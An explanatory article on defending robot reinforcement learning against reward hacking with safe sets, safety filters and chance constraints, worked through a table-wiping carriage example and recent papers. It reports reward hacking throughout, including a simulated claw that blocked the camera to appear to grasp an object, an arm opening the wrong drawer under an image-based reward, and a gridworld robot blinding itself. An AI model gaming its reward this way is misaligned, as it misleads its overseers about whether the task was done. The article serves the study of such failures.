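# Safe regions of state space as a defence against reward hacking in robots, and their limits under random dynamics

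## Reward hacking, safe sets and robot dynamics

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A robot tries an action, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-reward actions more likely. Engineers use this method to train robots to walk, fly and handle objects. Because the reward only approximates what the engineers want, a robot sometimes finds behaviour that scores well but fails to do the job or causes damage. Researchers call this reward hacking.

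One defence against reward hacking is to leave the reward unchanged and restrict the robot. The designers specify a set of acceptable states in advance, called the safe set, and require every skill (a learned policy for one kind of task, such as opening a drawer) to keep the robot inside it. How well this works depends on how predictable the robot's motion is and whether the unwanted behaviour lies outside the set.

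### A carriage that wipes a table

One example is a carriage that slides along a two-metre rail and wipes the table below. A camera photographs the table, and the carriage earns reward for dirt that no longer appears in the picture. A loose mat and some dirt lie on the table, and a vase stands near the middle.

The state is everything about this scene that bears on what happens next: the position x of the carriage, in metres from the middle of the rail, but also where the dirt and the mat lie and whether the vase is upright. The action is the command u, the distance that the controller orders the carriage to move in the next second. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the current state. With one step a second, the position follows

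x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where w is a disturbance, e.g. a slipping belt or a sticky patch on the table. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, use the same form for robots in general: the next state is a function of the current state, the command and some random noise. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write down the probability of each possible next state instead, given the current state and action. The two descriptions are equivalent, and either one makes the transition from state to state random.

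Suppose the carriage is at x = 0.90, ten centimetres from the end of the rail, and the disturbance never exceeds five centimetres in either direction. A command of 0.05 then takes it somewhere between 0.90 and 1.00. A command of 0.08 takes it somewhere between 0.93 and 1.03, which may be past the end. If the disturbance instead follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of five centimetres, even a command to stay put leaves about a 2.3 per cent chance that the carriage ends up beyond 1.00, since the end of the rail is two standard deviations away. A command back towards the middle makes that chance very small, but no command makes it zero, because a Gaussian disturbance has no maximum size.

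### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early description of reward hacking, as one of five research problems about accidents with learning systems. It describes reward hacking as a case where the designer's objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might disable its vision or cover messes with something opaque if it is rewarded for an office free of messes, and might make new messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them up.

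They traced part of the trouble to goals that a robot can only partly observe. The robot must bring the office into a certain condition but can check that condition only through imperfect sensors, so designers tend to base the reward on sensor readings. The carriage has this weakness. Its true objective, which is what the designers want whether or not anyone can measure it, is a clean table. Its proxy reward, the measurable score on which it trains, is the amount of dirt missing from a photograph. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing to achieve the true objective or working against it.

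Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

i.e. the proxy ranks π′ higher and the true reward ranks π higher. Say the table has ten spots of dirt. A policy that wipes honestly removes eight of them and scores 8 on both counts. A policy that drags the mat over all ten scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, once a robot may use any policy at all, including ones that choose at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is a strict standard, as they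 acknowledge. One bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training would never reach either of them.

Reward hacking also occurs in actual training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared video clips of a simulated robot claw and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The people saw the scene from a single angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to hold something it had not touched. The researchers had to add visual cues to help the judges see depth.

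The usual precaution, which also appears in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to record real task results separately from the training reward, but this can fall short. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that compares camera images with an instruction and estimates whether the robot has succeeded. They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm. Success rose from 10.8 per cent of trials before the training to 17.5 per cent after it, so a log of task success would have shown only improvement. But failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.0 per cent of trials, which suggests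 that the image-based reward caused the increase. Both drawers are in the same cabinet, within the arm's ordinary reach.

### The safe set

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a safe set as the region of states that the robot may occupy. For the carriage, this is every state with x between −1 and 1, where the carriage is still on the rail. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose safe set is the lane.

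A step is a safe transition if every possible outcome lies in the safe set. With the bounded disturbance, the command of 0.05 from x = 0.90 gives a safe transition, but the command of 0.08 does not. A safety filter can check each command the policy proposes and replace any that could lead out of the set. The filter keeps working only if every state in the set has at least one command that gives a safe transition, a property engineers call controlled invariance.

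*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already suggested confining robots to safe regions, under the name "bounded exploration". If designers know that even the worst action in part of the state space does limited or recoverable harm, they can let the robot experiment freely there. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a quadcopter flying high enough for a person or another program to rescue it after a mistake. They proposed bounded exploration to limit damage during learning, and treated reward hacking as a separate problem with its own remedies.

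Current practice also separates safe regions from defences against reward hacking. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents train robot arms on delicate jobs such as inserting pins into holes. The researchers restricted each robot to a safe operating region large enough for the task, and a robot that broke the limits immediately failed the trial and went through an automatic reset. The operating region does not protect the score. For a task with zip ties, the reward program does that by comparing two camera views to prevent false positives.

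### Three harms

The carriage can leave the safe set by running off the end of the rail. This can happen even with a flawless reward, because a command combined with an unlucky disturbance is enough to cause it.

It can also drag the mat over the dirt. This is reward hacking, because the photograph improves while the table stays dirty. The carriage stays in the interval from −1 to 1 throughout, so a safety filter that checks positions does not intervene.

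A robot may clean a table perfectly and earn its reward, but break a vase while doing so. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues attributed such damage to narrow objectives. If the reward covers only one aspect of a room, it gives no weight to anything else there, so the robot will break things for even a tiny gain in speed. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, or count only states with an upright vase as safe, but there are too many other breakable things to list. Side effects often don't interfere with the assigned task, and according to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a review of the subject, those that don't are typically hard to identify at design time. Side effects can also be random, as in the review's example of a robot that sometimes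 slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in only a fifth of its slips.

A single movement can be both a reward hack and the cause of a side effect, for example if the mat knocks over the vase on its way across the table. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one harm may do nothing about another.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains separate tests for the three. Each test is a small world of square cells in which the learning program receives a reward but has no access to a separate performance score.

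- On an island, a robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water, even while it is still learning. It receives its distance from the water as extra information. Reward and hidden score agree here.
- In a garden, the reward counts the tomato plants that look watered. If the robot steps into a certain cell it puts a bucket over its head, and then all the plants look watered. The hidden score counts the plants that really are.
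- In a room with a box in the way, the reward depends only on reaching a goal quickly. The hidden score subtracts points if the robot pushes the box against a wall or into a corner, where it may be impossible to move back.

Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms of the time. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differ, such as the garden and the room with the box. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any means of handling the mismatch. A safe set suits the island naturally, because its boundary is the shoreline, which the designer can see. A safe set could also exclude the bucket cell, but only if the designer knew about the bucket, and in the test's scenario the designer did not.

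### Hard constraints, chance constraints and penalties

When the motion is random, a requirement such as "stay on the rail" can mean several things. Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels, from guaranteed to encouraged.

A hard constraint must hold on every run, with no permitted probability of violation. For the carriage, this means −1 ≤ x(t) ≤ 1 at every step t, whatever the disturbance. Xiao and colleagues call their operating limits hard constraints, but a rule that ends a trial once the robot has crossed a limit is weaker, because it restricts what happens after a violation but does not by itself prevent one.

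A chance constraint permits violations with at most a stated probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, write it for a whole run of T steps:

P(x(t) is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the largest probability the designer accepts of the robot leaving the safe set within the stated number of steps. The words "for every t" matter because they make the condition cover all those steps together, whereas Brunke and colleagues write their version for each step separately. A probability that looks strict for one step can be loose for a whole run, so the designer has to say which period it covers. If the carriage stays on the rail with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through a ten-minute run of 600 steps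 with probability 0.999^600, or about 55 per cent. The steps of a real carriage are not independent, since each position depends on the last, so the true figure will differ.

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead limits an average, such as the expected number of seconds per run that the robot spends outside the set. Mestres and colleagues point out that this is not equivalent to a chance constraint. Suppose the limit is one second per run and the carriage could climb back onto the rail. A policy that leaves the set for one second in every run meets the limit, and so does one that leaves for 100 seconds in one run out of a hundred, but their exit probabilities are 100 per cent and 1 per cent. A tight enough limit on the average does cap the exit probability, but it also rules out some policies that rarely leave the set and stay out for a long time.

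A penalty is weaker still. The designer subtracts points whenever the carriage leaves the rail, and training weighs them against the rest of the reward. Suppose each spot of dirt removed earns 1 point and each exit loses 5. A hurried policy that removes ten more spots per run, but leaves the rail in one run out of ten, gains 10 points and loses 0.5 on average, so training moves towards it. If each exit loses 200 points, the same policy loses 20 on average, and training moves away from it. The designer has not stated in either case how often the carriage may leave the rail.

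In their paper *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning. Their main complaint is that the size of a penalty sets the trade-off between safety and performance, so somebody can relax the safety requirement by lowering the penalty in what looks like routine tuning. Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε smaller than 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of c times sin x, the minimum is never at arcsin ε, because it lies at π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which is far too cautious. The three accept penalties where the requirement is only a preference.

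According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car crash, but they require an accurate model of the robot and make its behaviour cautious. The review reserves softer limits for exploration in simulation and for errors from which the robot can recover. It advises combining the two by using penalties during training and a hard filter when the robot runs.

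### Four views

Researchers and engineers differ over how to protect a robot like the carriage. Some want a hard boundary and a proof that the robot never crosses it. Others think that under random motion such a proof is unattainable, or requires a robot too cautious to be useful, and would rather specify a probability of staying inside and meet it. A third group sees the reward as the problem, since the trick with the mat crosses no boundary. They would correct the reward or keep the learned policy close to one that people already trust. Some researchers would add limits on side effects to any of these measures, because a limit on position does not protect the vase. The disagreement is partly about whether a designer may accept any chance of an exit, and partly about how much designers can know beforehand, since a boundary helps only against dangers that somebody thought to put outside it.

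## The case for a hard boundary

Amodei and colleagues proposed bounded exploration, which lets a robot experiment freely in a region that its designers know to be safe. In a stricter form, designers who have a model of the robot, i.e. a way to predict where each action leads, can check before each action whether it would take the robot out of the region. Amodei and colleagues left open what counts as safe. It could mean that the robot can reverse whatever it does there, or only that the probability of a disaster is small.

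Advocates of a hard boundary want every action checked before the robot takes it, and they don't accept even a small probability of failure, at least where a failure would be catastrophic. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots safe, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give as examples a car that must never drive off the highway, a drone that must never fall out of the sky and a robotic prosthesis that must never force a joint past its range of motion. For such machines, they treat safety as a requirement that designers may not trade for speed or comfort.

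Hsu and colleagues point out that a chance constraint allows some catastrophic failures even when every assumption about the robot is correct. It can also hide a systematic fault. If a car mishandles a rare situation every time, its overall failure rate may still look acceptable. They do accept chance constraints where uncertainty is high and little is at stake, as with a robot vacuum cleaner.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee is always conditional, so critics misread it when they object, as they often do, that "absolute safety" is impossible. The designers state the conditions under which the robot will operate, such as the terrain, the weather and the behaviour of people nearby, and then prove that a specified kind of failure cannot happen under those conditions. For the carriage, the guarantee might be that it never leaves the rail as long as no disturbance exceeds ten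 centimetres, and it would no longer hold after a larger disturbance.

### Why a safe state is not enough

A drone that has not yet hit anything may already be flying towards a wall too fast to avoid it. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

The table-wiping carriage has the same problem once it has momentum. Suppose it moves at 0, 10, 20 or 30 centimetres a second, the motor can change that speed by at most 10 at the start of each second, and there is no disturbance. The carriage is 20 centimetres from the end of the rail and moving outwards at 30. The hardest braking slows it to 20 for the first second, which takes it exactly to the end, and to 10 for the next, which takes it off the rail. No command could have prevented this, even though the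 carriage was still on the rail throughout the first second.

The robot therefore has to stay in a controlled-invariant set. If f(x, u, w) is the state that follows from state x, command u and disturbance w, a set C is controlled-invariant when

for every x in C there is a command u such that f(x, u, w) is in C for every possible w.

A robot that starts in C and always picks such a command never leaves C. If C also lies within the states that the designers declared acceptable, the robot always stays safe. Hsu and colleagues reserve the name "safe set" for controlled-invariant sets that contain no failure states.

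Finding a controlled-invariant set is easy. A robot that stands still in an empty room will not collide with anything. But Hsu and colleagues point out that customers may return a robot that does nothing. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. A useful robot needs as much room as possible, so engineers look for the largest controlled-invariant set. There is exactly one, because, as *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) notes, any union of controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant.

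### Finding the largest controlled-invariant set

The standard algorithm, which Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, credit to the engineer Dimitri Bertsekas, works by deletion:

1. Start with every state in the safe set.
2. For each remaining state, look for a command whose every possible outcome is also a remaining state. If there is none, delete the state.
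3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

For the carriage with momentum, on a rail divided into steps of 10 centimetres, the first pass deletes three states near each end: at the very end moving outwards at 20 or 30, and 10 centimetres from it moving outwards at 30. From each of these, the carriage runs off within a second whatever the motor does. The first pass keeps the state from the earlier example, 20 centimetres from the end and moving outwards at 30, because full braking keeps the carriage on the rail for one more second. But that braking leads to a state the first pass deleted, so the second pass deletes this one too. The third pass deletes nothing. The remaining states set a speed limit that tightens towards the end of the rail. A carriage moving outwards at 30 must be at least 30 centimetres from the end, and one moving at 20 must be at least 10 centimetres from it.

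With a finite number of states, the algorithm always stops at the largest controlled-invariant set inside the safe set. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. The passes only remove states, so they must end. If K is a controlled-invariant set inside the safe set, every state in K has a command that keeps the robot in K. As long as all of K remains, no pass can delete any of it, so the final set contains every such K.

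The original carriage, whose command u directly sets the distance moved, is simpler. Let the disturbance be at most 0.1 metres and the command at most 0.3 in either direction. After a command u from position x, the carriage ends up somewhere between x + u − 0.1 and x + u + 0.1. All of these positions are on the rail exactly when

|x + u| ≤ 0.9

Even at x = 1, the end of the rail, a command of −0.1 satisfies this condition. The first pass therefore deletes nothing, and the whole rail is controlled-invariant.

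A safety filter can also use this inequality as its rule. Suppose the carriage is at x = 0.8 and the policy requests +0.3. These add up to 1.1, so the filter replaces the request with the nearest permitted command, +0.1, and the carriage ends up between 0.8 and 1.0. The filter would leave a request for −0.2 unchanged. At x = 1, it changes even a request to stay put to −0.1, because a disturbance could otherwise push the carriage off.

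When position and speed can take any value in a range, the passes may go on forever. Stopping early generally leaves a set that is too large, because it still contains states from which the robot cannot stay inside. For linear systems such as the carriage, Rungger and Tabuada treat the disturbance as slightly larger than it is. The passes then end after a finite number, and the remaining set is controlled-invariant, though it may be a little smaller than the largest such set. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of passes. Sometimes the algorithm deletes every state, which means that no policy can guarantee to keep the robot inside.

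### Three kinds of safety filter

Hsu and colleagues call a safety filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it replaces only commands that could take the robot out of the largest controlled-invariant set. Real filters approximate this in different ways.

Most of the computation for a reachability-based filter happens before the robot runs. For each state, engineers compute the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it acted as well as possible and the disturbances were as bad as possible. For the carriage with momentum, 20 centimetres from the end and moving at 30, this value is −10 centimetres, because even under full braking it would stop 10 centimetres past the end of the rail. At the same speed but 30 centimetres from the end, the value is zero. The states with a value of zero or more make up the largest controlled-invariant set. While the robot runs, the filter looks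 up the values of all the states a command could lead to. If they are all acceptable, the command goes through. Otherwise, a safety controller takes over and issues the command that best preserves the margin.

This kind of filter comes closest to the perfect one, but computing it means covering the whole state space. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) puts the practical limit at about six continuous dimensions. A freely moving rigid body has twelve, counting its position, orientation and velocities. Neural networks can approximate the values for larger robots, but without the guarantee.

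A barrier-function filter uses a formula instead. The designer looks for a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the original carriage, h(x) = 1 − |x| will do, which is the distance to the nearer end of the rail. At every step the filter solves an optimisation problem, given here in the form that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use for robots that act in discrete steps:

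minimise ‖u − u_req‖² over the available commands u
subject to h(next state) ≥ ρ h(current state)

Here u_req is the command the policy requested, and the designer chooses ρ between 0 and 1. The filter picks the command closest to u_req that keeps h at or above ρ times its current value at the next step. After k steps h is still at least ρ^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. With ρ = 0.5 and no disturbance, a carriage at x = 0.8 may advance by at most 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, so it slows down smoothly as it approaches the end. With ρ = 0 and the worst disturbance included, the constraint again reduces to |x + u| ≤ 0.9.

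The hard part is finding a valid barrier function h. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a comparison of several designs, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn that a purely geometric rule may later leave the robot with no command that satisfies it. Distance to the end of the rail fails in this way once the carriage has momentum, because it is still positive 20 centimetres from the end even when the carriage is moving too fast to stop in time. A valid h has to take speed into account.

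A predictive filter simulates the near future while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues describe a common version, which relies on a backup policy such as braking to a halt:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter simulates the robot following the policy for one control interval and then the backup policy for a fixed time.
3. If the simulated path stays in the safe set throughout and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be controlled-invariant, such as standing still, the robot carries out the command.
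4. If not, the robot follows the backup policy.

Every command that passes the filter comes with a tested plan for stopping, so the robot can always fall back on the most recent plan. Amodei and colleagues illustrated a similar idea with an aircraft that may dive towards the ground as long as a trusted policy can pull it out in time. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies predictive filtering to car racing, where the filter must decide in real time whether to pass on or modify a driving command close to the car's physical limits.

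Predictive filters don't need the largest controlled-invariant set, but they can be overcautious. Kim and colleagues attribute this to testing whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, because a command may fail that test even though the policy would have stayed safe on its own. Gatekeeper, one of the designs they compare, reduces the problem by searching for the longest time the policy can remain in control before the backup must take over. Their analysis assumes motion without disturbances. Under random motion, a filter must check every path the disturbances could produce to guarantee safety with certainty, which takes more computation and makes the filter more cautious.

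Shields are similar to these filters. Oh and colleagues explain that engineers build a shield from a simplified model with a finite number of states, whereas a safety filter works on the robot's original, often continuous, states. Because the shield's model is finite, the deletion algorithm is sure to stop. But the shield's guarantee applies to the physical robot only if the model includes every transition the robot can actually make.

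All these designs depend on good information and timing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action the robot can physically perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The filter also has to finish its calculation before the next command is due.

### Learning with a filter in place

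Many researchers have suspected that a filter makes a robot learn worse. A policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep issuing unsafe commands, and the robot then jerks back and forth as the filter overrides them. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not worsen the robot's performance in the long run.

This approach treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. When the policy requests action a in state s, the filter maps it to φ(s, a), which the robot carries out. The robot's next state and reward therefore depend on φ(s, a) rather than a. A training algorithm that learns with the filter in place does not need to account for safety.

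The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The largest controlled-invariant set contains at least one state and includes its own boundary, and every training run starts inside it.
- A perfect filter for this set exists and does not change over time.
- The transition probabilities and the reward also stay the same over time, and the reward has an upper and a lower limit.
- Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step.

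The sets and functions must also meet some technical conditions. The motion may be random, as long as every state in the set has an action that keeps all possible outcomes inside the set.

The theorem has three parts. The first is that the robot never leaves the set during training, whatever actions the algorithm proposes, because it starts inside and the filter only allows actions that keep it there.

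Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered world. The filtered world is itself such a problem, with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply as long as their other conditions hold, e.g. that the robot tries a wide enough range of actions.

The third claim is about performance. If a policy comes within ε of the best achievable score in the filtered world, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best score that any never-failing policy could achieve. To see why, write V(s) for the best expected future reward from state s. Choosing the best request in the filtered world means maximising

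r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] over all actions a

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Choosing the best action under a hard constraint means maximising

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] over safe actions a only

A perfect filter turns every request into a safe action and leaves safe requests unchanged, so its outputs are exactly the safe actions and the two maxima are equal. This holds in every state, and the equation for V has only one solution when γ is below 1, so both problems have the same V. On the carriage at x = 0.8, requests for +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3 all produce a movement command of +0.1, so allowing the larger requests doesn't change the maximum. The robot also loses nothing by staying in the largest controlled-invariant set, since Oh and colleagues also show that every policy has some probability of failing outside it.

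The theorem's comparison is with the best policy that never fails, so a policy that accepts some risk may score higher. The theorem covers the final result, not how quickly the robot reaches it. "Best" means earning the most reward, even if the reward doesn't match the true objective.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated problems for comparing safe learning methods. In one, a small two-wheeled car drives to a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the other, it circles as fast as it can along a marked line inside a wall. The car's sensors produce 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact reachability calculation, so the researchers trained neural networks to supply a fallback policy and estimate the value of each state.

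They built two filters from these networks. One relied on the estimated values. The other simulated the fallback policy up to 100 steps ahead and approved a command only if the car could safely come to a near standstill. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and counted violations over 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

The simulating filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some because of errors in the neural network, but fewer than either unfiltered method. One unfiltered method ended the run after a violation, and the other limited the expected cost of violations. On the goal task, the filtered policies scored about as well as the run-ending method, and the other unfiltered method caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned fastest and scored highest.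 Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because driving faster on that task brings the car closer to the wall, and the filter prevents crashes that would waste time.

The count of zero covers only the task policy's training. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps, more than ten times as long. The tests also ran entirely in simulation, where a filter's forecasts can be much more accurate than they could be for a physical robot.

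### Filters and limits on physical robots

Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to benefit from a filter without running one after deployment. A humanoid has little time and computing power for each command, and sensor noise makes its state harder for a filter to estimate. Their method, CBF-RL, uses a barrier-function filter only during training in simulation. The policy also loses reward whenever the filter corrects it, so it learns to issue commands that need no correction.

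Training requires millions of corrections, so they used a version of the optimisation problem with a formula for its answer. Let a be the direction in which h increases fastest, and let b = −αh, where α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If a·u_req is at least b, the command stands. Otherwise the filter replaces it with

u_req + (b − a·u_req) a / ‖a‖²

This removes just enough of the movement towards the boundary and leaves movement along it unchanged. The formula is derived for continuous time, and Yang and colleagues showed that the error from using it in a simulation with discrete steps becomes negligible as the steps get shorter.

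The first test of the method used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
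| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without it, apparently because it had come to depend on the filter's corrections. Adding the safety reward largely fixed this, but with the filter off, a policy trained with both was less than one percentage point better than one trained with the reward alone. The gap widened to about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion during training.

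Policies trained with CBF-RL steered a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, around obstacles even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. The robot also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, but caught its feet and stumbled on them when running a policy trained without CBF-RL. These are good results for a walking robot, but they do not establish a hard boundary, because nothing prevents an unsafe command once the filter is off. In the navigation test, the robot failed about seven times as often without the filter.

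In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the filter on and added an opponent. Two four-legged robots compete to reach each other's touchdown line on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers call a policy "exploitable" if an opponent can find and use its weaknesses, which is unrelated to exploiting a reward. They extended Oh and colleagues' theorem to such games. If both players train with perfect filters until neither can gain by changing its policy, neither can gain by switching to any other safe policy in the original game.

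In simulation, the policies that Wu and colleagues trained with a filter won 76.5 per cent of games against the other methods and avoided violations in 90.0 per cent. The strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points against these policies, and by 54 to 75 points against the other methods. Adding the same filter to the other methods' policies after training raised their share of violation-free games by up to 22.4 points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that a policy has to train with its filter to play well.

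Wu and colleagues also ran one-on-one games between the robot and a human, with one attacking and the other defending. The robot reached the line in seven of ten attacks and held the human off in seven of ten defences. It avoided violations in eight of the attacks and nine of the defences. One rival policy avoided all violations in defence by wandering passively across the field, but it never stopped the human. The filter in these experiments is a learned approximation, and it fell well short of preventing every violation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for imperfect filters.

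Simpler limits can be more dependable. In the robot laboratory of Xiao and colleagues, a robot fails the trial if it crosses an operating limit. AI coding agents help write these limits during a setup phase, with human feedback. The limits are then fixed, and the agents that later improve the policies cannot change them. The grippers also close with a bounded force instead of to a set width, and the low-level controller enforces that bound whatever the policy outputs. This matters because eight robot stations run unattended. If a part is out of place, the gripper stalls safely against it instead of pushing until something breaks.

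## The case for a stated probability of staying inside

Proving that a robot never crosses a hard boundary requires a limit on how large disturbances can be. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so engineers who work with it usually choose an acceptable probability of crossing and try to prove that the true probability is no higher. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) takes this approach for robots with Gaussian disturbances.

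Even when disturbances have a maximum size, planning for the largest one can make a robot too cautious. In *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019) object that worst-case methods treat the disturbance as an opponent, although "most vehicles are not involved in pursuit-evasion games". Engineers who have recorded enough disturbances can estimate how often each size occurs and give less weight to the rare ones.

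A hard guarantee also leaves a probability unstated. If engineers prove that the carriage stays on the rail as long as no disturbance exceeds ten centimetres, its owner still needs to know how often larger ones occur. A chance constraint includes that risk in the guarantee.

### The exit probability

For a robot that starts at x(0), the exit probability over N steps is

P_exit = P(x(t) is outside the safe set for some t from 0 to N)

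With δ as the largest acceptable value, the training problem becomes

maximise the expected total reward
subject to P_exit ≤ δ

A policy that solves this problem may use all of δ, even if it could easily be safer. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A machine chooses once between doing nothing, which has no cost but always fails, and trying, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The designer requires success in at least 25 per cent of runs. The policy with the lowest average cost is to toss a coin and try only on heads, which succeeds in exactly 25 per cent of runs, although always trying would succeed in 50 per cent.

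Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy took a long, safe route on most runs and occasionally abandoned the delivery to save power. They propose counting only the cost of safe runs, because fuel saved by an aircraft that crashes doesn't matter. This lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs. They accept that trading safety violations against cost can make sense when the violations are mild and reversible, such as an office getting a few degrees too warm. A flawed reward would further strengthen the incentive to use up the permitted risk.

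Schmid and colleagues solve their problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and needs a model of the robot. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) applies the same technique to the original problem. Mestres and colleagues do without a model and learn from trial runs instead. Each update of the policy has three stages:

1. Run the current policy many times, recording the reward and whether each run left the safe set.
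2. Estimate which change to the policy would raise the reward fastest, and how changes would affect the exit probability.
3. Make the change closest to the reward-raising one that still respects a limit on how the exit probability may move.

Mestres and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays close to the limit throughout training. How close it stays depends on any bias in the estimates and on the number of runs. Their formula requires about 120,000 runs per update to estimate the exit probability to within one percentage point, with at most a 1 per cent chance of a worse error at each update. A second condition, on the estimated direction of change, requires more runs as the policy gains parameters. They trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a physical humanoid and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that this implementation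 did not meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

### Four kinds of limit

Engineers limit other quantities besides the exit probability. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and the carriage can return to the rail after leaving it.

- A per-step limit caps the probability of being outside at each step, say at 1 per cent.
- A whole-run limit caps the exit probability, again at 1 per cent.
- An expected-cost limit caps the average of a cost added up over the run. If each step outside costs 1, the corresponding limit is an average of one step outside per run.
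- A tail-risk limit looks only at the worst runs. Here, the furthest point the carriage reaches, averaged over the worst 1 per cent of runs, must not lie beyond the end of the rail.

The table applies these limits to four imaginary policies. Every excursion goes ten centimetres past the end.

| What the policy does | Per-step | Whole-run | Expected cost | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves for one step in every run, at a random moment | met | broken | met | broken |
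| Leaves for one step in every run, always at step 50 | broken | broken | met | broken |
| Leaves in one run in 100 and stays out for 50 steps | met | met | met | broken |
| Leaves for one step in one run in 200, and otherwise stays at least 20 cm from the end | met | met | met | met |

The expected-cost limit admits all four policies. The whole-run limit excludes the first two, but it doesn't restrict what happens in the rare run where the carriage leaves the rail. The carriage can then stay off for any length of time and travel any distance without changing the exit probability.

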